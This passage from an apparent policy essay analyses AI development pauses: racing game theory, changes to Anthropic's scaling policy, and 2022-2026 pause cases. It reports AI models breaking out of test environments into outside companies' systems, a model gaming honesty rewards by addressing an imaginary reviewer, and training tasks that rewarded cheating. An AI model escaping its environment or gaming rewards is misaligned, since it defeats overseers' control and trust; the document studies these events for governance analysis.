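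That rule concerns deployment. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the instruction to halt development, and OpenAI says this framework may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties. If the law covers only the compliance documents, a company could break its most demanding promise to pause and still comply with the law.

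## The argument that rivals will not stop

A developer that pauses while its competitors continue gives up its own benefits, but everyone still faces the risk from the competitors. The risk may even rise if a less careful competitor takes the lead as a result. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and the escape clauses about rivals in AI companies' safety frameworks depend on it.

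The argument is about marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given what others are doing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if two developers continue and 15 percent if only one does. Each adds a marginal risk of 5 percentage points. A developer considering a pause on its own should weigh the benefits it would forgo against those 5 points, because the other 15 would remain.

### Two developers

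Suppose these developers compete for a market worth 100. If both continue, each gets half. If one pauses, the other gets 80. If both pause, the risk disappears, but the delay reduces each developer's share from 50 to 45. A catastrophe destroys the market and causes each developer a further loss *K*, which covers everything else its leaders would lose or care about. When both continue, each developer's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × *K*.

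| *K* | Both pause | Continue while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival continues | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 20 |
| 300 | 45 | 23 | −28 | −20 |
| 500 | 45 | −7 | −58 | −60 |

When *K* is 100, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whether its rival pauses (53 against 45) or continues (20 against 2). Both therefore continue and get 20 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had paused.

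When *K* is 300, the developers are in an assurance game, where each would pause if it were sure the other would. A developer gets 45 if both pause and 23 if it continues while its rival pauses. If the rival continues, continuing is still slightly better than pausing. A developer should therefore pause if it thinks there is more than a 27 percent chance that its rival will too.

When *K* is 500, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a *K* of about 153 and stops being an assurance game at 460. People who agree about the competition can therefore disagree about which game the companies are playing, because they disagree about the danger.

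The result changes if the rival is less careful. Suppose the risk would rise to 22 percent if the more careful developer paused and the other took the lead. The careful developer's marginal risk is then −2 points, and it should continue as long as the rival does, however large *K* is. This holds only if its presence makes the outcome safer, for example because it finishes first or because others adopt its safety research. Every developer can believe this about itself, but they cannot all be more careful than their rivals.

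### How competition erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety competitors would give up to win. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

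Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s × e*. In return, it accepts an extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if this is above 1. Twice as many teams therefore means half as much safety. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

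| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 10 | Five teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

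Knowledge also raises the risk in most cases. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a lead of 0.3 at full enmity allows a safety level of only 0.3. (If skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, the companies shift towards speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, in the second row of the payoff table, both developers expect to lose 20 by continuing, but a developer that paused alone would expect to lose 28. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition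 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win.

### When rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) analyses two companies that can watch each other and stop permanently at any time. Each company keeps going, whatever its rival does, while the hazard is lower than the rate at which progress raises its profits. Once the hazard is higher, each prefers to stop if the other does too. If both can see a stop immediately, the race always ends by that point, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too.

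If news of a stop travels slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes. Distrust can have the same effect. In one example, each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If the model's rates are yearly, the companies can still stop simultaneously when detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they never stop. When it takes less than that, a company becomes willing to stop first. Better monitoring can therefore make things worse at first, because it reduces the risk to each company of continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The example assumes a very high chance of disaster, about 63 percent in the first year, so the pattern matters more than the particular delays.

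These results assume that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems keep producing state risk, raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because companies already facing severe danger have less future profit to protect.

Pauses are temporary in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a speed *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leader's technology gets ahead of it. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. If the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two limits:

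- below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), lasting cooperation on pacing breaks down, because either company would gain by racing;
- between that limit and (1 − *g*) × *α*, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves;
- above the higher limit, pacing can sustain itself, but racing at all times cannot.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company with a small lead gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit by racing immediately. If it slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by the same formulas, 0.370 if the rival slows down too. Slowing down first is worth trying if the chance that the rival will then slow down too is more than about 17 percent.

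The 2026 models therefore weaken the claim that competition makes a pause pointless, especially when the danger is high. But they assume that both companies know the hazard. A rival that thinks the danger is small will race even if the facts would justify stopping, and a signal of restraint will not change that unless it also raises the rival's estimate of the danger.

### Small shares of a large risk

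Any developer can use the argument from marginal risk. If five developers each create an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 23 percent. If one pauses, the risk falls by only about 4 percentage points, so all five may decide that their own share is too small to justify stopping. If each developer were certain to cause the catastrophe alone, one developer's pause would not reduce the risk at all, so each would have a marginal risk of zero.

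Companies also have reason to ignore part of the risk they do add, because a catastrophe would destroy their rivals' prospects as well as their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this cause of racing from impatience and the contest to be first. One remedy is to make companies liable for more of the harm, although no court could collect damages after human extinction. *The Suicide Region* (2025) derives the level of liability that would make waiting worthwhile again. In the payoff table, liability that raised *K* from 100 to more than 153 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

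Defenders of continuing can reply that a company controls only its own conduct, so it should judge its own decision by marginal risk. On this view, the combined risk from all developers is a reason for governments to restrain them together, not for one company to stop alone. This reply is correct if a pause would not affect what anyone else does.

### Whether a pause would move anyone

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued in August 2026 that the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the situation was so dangerous that each company should stop, and that if one stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. The policy writer Samuel Hammond disagreed in the same debate, saying that the companies felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China.

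Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some support for Irving's second point. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Laboratory evidence also suggests that rivals respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one, while their own previous choice made hardly any difference. However, people playing for small stakes may not behave like companies.

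Competition alone can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may release AI too early because being first brings an advantage, or wait too long because they can learn from a rival's experience.

A leader's pause may slow its followers even if they don't want to cooperate. Writers in Lawfare argue that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up. If so, the leader's marginal risk is larger than it looks, because it includes some of the risk from the progress others make by copying it.

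The case for continuing is stronger where rivals can advance on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would cede the lead to China, whose freely available models are catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies investing heavily in safety may fall behind faster competitors, and that countries may face the same trade-off.

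How long a developer can pause without being overtaken therefore depends on its lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a large lead makes a company less willing to wait for its rival to catch up, because it has more profit to lose. The companies that could pause longest may thus be reluctant to give up their leads.

### "We will if they will"

A developer can avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone by promising to pause only if its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans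 lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models.

The payoffs determine what such a promise needs. In the assurance game, each developer wants to pause if the other does, so reliable information is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knows its rival has paused still gains 8 by continuing, so the agreement also needs a penalty greater than 8.

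Two companies can also each promise to stop if the other does, and then both continue because each is waiting for the other. They need a common date or a shared trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* earlier proposed that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent said developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Hammond proposes an industry agreement, narrowly exempted from antitrust law, under which an independent organisation would test models, monitor their use inside companies and enforce coordinated delays.

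Checking public releases isn't enough, because a company could pause them while building stronger models in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of temporary pauses, the longer new models stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheater can build before its rival reacts. When the hazard is between the two limits, pacing may last only if that period is short enough. To shorten it, they suggest using outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as METR.

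Amodei has proposed such evaluators, and Anthropic has committed to admitting them. Karpf doubts that they would be independent in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the government's power behind them. Evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply for much better-paid jobs at the company they were checking. Paying them as much as the company does would make them depend on funders with an interest in the company. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and would benefit from Amodei's proposals. These objections apply less to a system in which a government pays the evaluators and can punish violations.

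### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools existed for slowing everyone down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, but they asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

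akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By September there were 1,386. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, named among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. An early count in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped with the wording.

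The signatories differed in what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

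Nate Soares called the statement "softpedaling". He objected that its opening understated a possible catastrophe by calling a good future "not guaranteed", and that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could control a superintelligence that improved itself. The vagueness helped to attract signatures, so their number is weak evidence of how many employees would support a pause.

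Senator Bernie Sanders went further than the statement and wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, asking them to keep their promises and pause. Other critics objected to any government role, some because they feared international tyranny and others because they thought intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

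## What happened when AI companies faced a pause

AI companies have paused or delayed their work several times since 2022, but almost never because a written trigger required it. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

Of the delays that have ended, the longest came before any AI company had a safety framework. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Amodei said the company had arguably passed up the chance to have ChatGPT's success itself, with "real commercial consequences". This may be the largest benefit an AI company has given up out of caution. But nobody in 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic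 did not know how much it was giving up.

### May 2025: safeguards instead of a pause

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but its policy required the safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was well below that threshold.

Anthropic later described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

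A written trigger therefore applied, and the benefit at stake was the sale of Anthropic's best model. The policy called for a pause only if the safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic judged that they were ready. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards at "reasonable costs" to the company.

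Whether the safeguards were ready depended on the security standard. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic dates version 2.2, which exempted more insiders from that standard, to eight days before the release. If Anthropic could not stop its own employees from stealing the model's weights, the earlier wording could have forced it to find an interim measure or delay the release. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could prevent such theft. But because it changed the standard so soon before having to meet it, the episode doesn't show that it would obey a fixed one.

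The episode is still the best evidence that a trigger can be useful. Anthropic developed its classifiers to comply with the policy, and it says the work went faster because the policy required safeguards before a model could launch. A trigger can therefore improve safety without causing a pause, because the company knows it will have to pause if the safeguards are late.

### February 2026: Anthropic drops the commitment

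Anthropic had described version 2.2 of its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans, recommendations and published assessments.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must pause training or withhold the model, depending on which safeguard is missing | No general commitment to pause |
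| Required safeguards | A fixed set for each level of capability | One set that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, mostly still undefined | A public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic does not treat as "hard commitments" |
| Published assessment | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | A report every three to six months on the overall risk, weighed against the benefits |
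| Rivals | A footnote that allows weaker safeguards | An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors" |

In the appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise is therefore weakest when rivals are close, which is when a delay would most harm Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

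Anthropic also used to weigh benefits in advance, when it set the required safeguards. With the new risk reports, it weighs risks and benefits together each time it reports. In the earlier worked example, where a promise to pause fails once the benefit passes 750, this amounts to dropping the promise and recalculating for each report.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, including ambiguous tests and a lack of political support. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case. Governments had also moved slowly, and the United States had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth over safety.

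The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

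Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, put more weight on competition. Firstpost quoted him as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think it made sense for one company to make commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, also defended the change. He had always seen the original policy as a first attempt that would need major revision. In his view, such policies were supposed to lead to regulation, and voluntary pauses by single companies were never the main aim. He might have favoured a different policy if there had been broad political support for slowing AI down as much as safety required. Without that support, he feared that asking for too much could do harm.

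The benefits had also grown, at least for Anthropic, although the company did not give this as a reason. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026, about six times as much. According to the earlier analysis of broken promises, a commitment to pause becomes hard to keep in such circumstances. But Anthropic's stated reasons would also explain the change if its value had stayed the same, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

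### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Another wrote that people had chosen jobs because of the commitment. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause.

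Karnofsky agreed that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of who had made plans because of it. He also pointed out that his earlier essays on such commitments had discussed escape clauses for cases where less careful rivals were catching up.

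One critic answered that a company that meant its policy to depend on what other companies did could have stated this plainly. The critic also argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if its leaders can change the commitment whenever they think a pause is a bad idea.

The defence that Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional is only partly convincing. Version 2.2 of its policy had an escape clause about rivals, but Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of meeting the clause's conditions. It followed its own amendment procedure, so it broke no rule, but people who trusted the words "we will pause training" had good reason to feel misled.

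The political argument also has a weakness, because what AI companies say affects the political climate. Karnofsky himself wrote that these decisions should not be left to the companies. Some critics thought Anthropic should therefore say loudly and publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei described a pause as neither possible nor desirable, although he supports a slower pace and laws to enforce it.

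Williams and Freund thought that whether the new version did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They valued the transparency of the roadmap and risk reports, but noted that both still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to report about itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

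### The policy after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, from April, it clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thought them appropriate, even if the policy did not require them. Anthropic said this had also been true of version 3.0. The commitment had thus changed from requiring a pause under stated conditions to allowing one whenever the company saw fit.

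The same version clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, but doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

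Anthropic's written policy now provides for stronger outside scrutiny, which used to cover only procedure. In certain circumstances, version 3.0 requires reviewers with access to a nearly complete risk report to publicly assess the company's reasoning and decisions. When Anthropic published that version, it said that none of its models yet required such a review. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

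Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what replaced the trigger. It assesses the danger from models with harmful goals of their own using an argument built from eight claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists limitations, such as that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that the 186-page document also revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had publicly named at the time. The report gives critics much more to examine than a statement that a model has or has not crossed a line, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop if they find a flaw in the argument.

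### Spring 2026: a restricted release and a month of repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. Its policy did not require this restriction.

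Anthropic stood to lose revenue by not selling its most capable model to everyone. It has not said how much it lost, but it kept part of the benefit because its partners and staff could use the model. It later sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and continued to offer Mythos 5 without those safeguards to selected partners. The restriction limited who could use the most dangerous capabilities, but the company continued to develop them.

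Anthropic was also fixing problems in its training that spring, mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company had undone three days of this training for Mythos Preview because the model had started addressing an imaginary reviewer and earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive caveats.

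By April, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Some rewarded cheating and others were broken. Anthropic returned the faulty tasks to training only after repairing them.

About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy during the same period, and product teams stopped developing most new features. No written trigger had started this effort, but each team had to meet strict written criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria are an advantage over a pause of fixed length, because nobody can tell from the date alone whether the repairs are finished.

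### Summer 2026: OpenAI pauses part of its training

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), shows that only one part of the work paused for two weeks, although news reports often described what followed as a two-week pause in training. The table shows the situation on 18 August.

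| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold, while smaller runs tested the safeguards |
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Paused immediately, then resumed case by case under new controls |
| Work on Astra, its next model | Some continued, but a significant number of tasks remained paused until they met new security requirements |

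OpenAI described the whole effort as a temporary slowdown in scaling. It did not announce a pause in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

The case comes closest to a pause caused by a written trigger. OpenAI gave two reasons for its decision: the breach, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which its framework calls for a halt. On 7 August, when it could no longer rule this out, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. But it let some of Astra's training continue where the new security requirements were met, although a literal reading of the framework would suggest a complete halt.

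OpenAI says that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives few figures, but says that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that some work was still paused and that OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra, its next major model. The benefit at stake was therefore an earlier launch, since OpenAI had not cancelled the model.

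Anthropic made a similar decision after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. It paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review or a better monitoring system. Version 3.4 of its policy did not require the pause.

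Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. The article also warned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

Others thought the pauses showed how much still depended on the companies' goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that the field needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Gizmodo accused the leading companies of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had reason both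 to look careful and to keep developing models.

### November 2026: Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put the company's value at $1.75 trillion at the end of that day and noted that it now faced shareholder pressure to make profits. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, had already advised investors to ask whether the people with the power to pause a release would still have that power after a missed revenue target.

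Anthropic also faced pressure to slow down. The day before trading began, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for pursuing AI that can build better versions of itself. On the first day of trading, Amodei told an interviewer that AI research had been moving at 60 miles an hour and could now move at 200, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on safety. Even at 90, the company would be moving faster than before.

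On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he said the company had decided to require better alignment and better protection of the model's weights than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which could set it back more than the delay itself.

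It is not entirely clear whether a written condition played a part. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy by 19 November. The policy's one remaining promise to delay applies when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. Amodei, however, stressed how small the leads are and described the delay as a voluntary decision to meet a higher standard.

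Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and its rivals did not slow down, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. The effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive worldwide looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, estimated that the training delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days, or less than half a day for every week of delay. Other companies were still training their models, and Anthropic itself continued smaller-scale research.

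These figures measure different things, since a delay can be expensive for one company but barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system, as the argument from marginal risk would suggest. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, they could be worth much more than two or three days. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether it has.

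Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a great loss. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, a gain that would be worth more than $120 billion at the value they reached on the first day of trading. Share prices move for many reasons, and some investors may have thought that fewer accidents or better relations with governments would make up for the lost time. But because the shares rose, we can infer little from this delay about how the company would behave if caution made them fall.

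Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in building AI safely. This condition is much vaguer than the one the company dropped in February, because it depends entirely on what its leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz is right, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

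### Triggers and discretionary pauses compared

| Case | Did a written trigger apply? | What stopped, and for how long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | No, none existed | Release, about six months | Perhaps the chance to launch before ChatGPT |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, but Anthropic judged its safeguards ready | Nothing | "Reasonable" spending on safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | General sale, with no end date | Lost sales, amount unpublished |
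| Anthropic's training tasks, April 2026 | No | Changes to the tasks, about a month | New features postponed and staff moved |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | In part | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, the largest run for longer | A later release for Astra, and more computing power for monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | No | Riskier reinforcement learning, several weeks | Unpublished |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Apparently not | Pretraining of the next model, at least six weeks, and general release of new models | Part of a lead of a few months |

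AI companies have paused more often by choice than because a trigger required it. Anthropic has paused more since it dropped its commitment than it did while the commitment was in force. Triggers may still be useful, however. The commitment may have prevented a pause in 2025 by making the company prepare its safeguards in time, and a trigger that always worked this way would never cause a pause. There were also more occasions to stop in 2026 than in 2023 because the models were far more dangerous.

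Nearly all of these decisions postponed a benefit rather than giving it up. Apart from the unknown sales of Mythos Preview, the only benefit a company may have lost for good is Anthropic's chance to launch before ChatGPT. The pauses in training lasted weeks, and the earlier worked example shows why that makes them a weak test. In that example, a year's pause reduced the benefit by 10 percent, so six weeks would reduce it by about 1.2 percent. If a six-week pause revealed whether the system was dangerous, pausing would be better than launching without a pause whenever the benefit was below 6,500, which is more than twenty times the loss from a catastrophe. Even a company that expected enormous benefits should therefore accept a pause that short, if it learned enough from it.

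A six-week pause is unlikely to reveal that much. If it exposed only one dangerous system in ten, the limit would fall to 650, and a developer who expected a benefit of 1,000 should launch. When the expected benefit is very large, the case for a short pause therefore depends on what the developer learns or fixes during it. OpenAI and Anthropic have described new monitoring and better isolation of their test environments. These are real improvements, but neither company has published an estimate of how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

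Except for the first Claude, every case in the table comes from a period of about eighteen months, and all of them come from two companies that chose to disclose them. If a company looked at doubtful evidence, decided no threshold had been crossed and carried on, it probably left no public record. Both summer pauses followed embarrassing breaches, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend. No company in these cases faced a clear written duty to stop for many months while a rival was about to overtake it.

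## Limits on risk and speed in place of a full stop

Under a pause trigger, a developer has to go from full speed to a stop, possibly when stopping would sacrifice the most benefit. A limit on speed or risk would apply from the start and restrict the developer only as much as necessary. Supporters call this pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and complains that no one knows what that would involve. Two economic models and several policy proposals from 2026 offer possible answers.

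### A cap on how fast a technology can grow

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and cannot scale it back. The developer learns about the technology both by waiting and by scaling it up, and may know things that the regulator does not. It is more eager to scale up than society is, because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains or bears an unusually small share of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how eager the developer is.

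The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the developer to go faster. The developer may go slower, and pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap. The regulator adjusts its plans for the cap as evidence comes in.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 a year at full scale if it is safe. If it is dangerous, full scale causes damage of 300 a year, and half scale causes a quarter as much. The chance of danger is 20 percent, and everyone learns the truth after a year. Over two years, starting at a scale *l* has an expected value of

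*80 + 80 × l − 120 × l²*

The first 80 comes from going to full scale in the second year if the technology is safe. The last term is the expected damage over both years, since nobody can scale back a dangerous technology. The best starting scale is one third, which is worth about 93, compared with 80 for waiting a year and 40 for going to full scale at once. The regulator should therefore cap the scale at one third in the first year, and lift the cap in the second only if the technology is safe.

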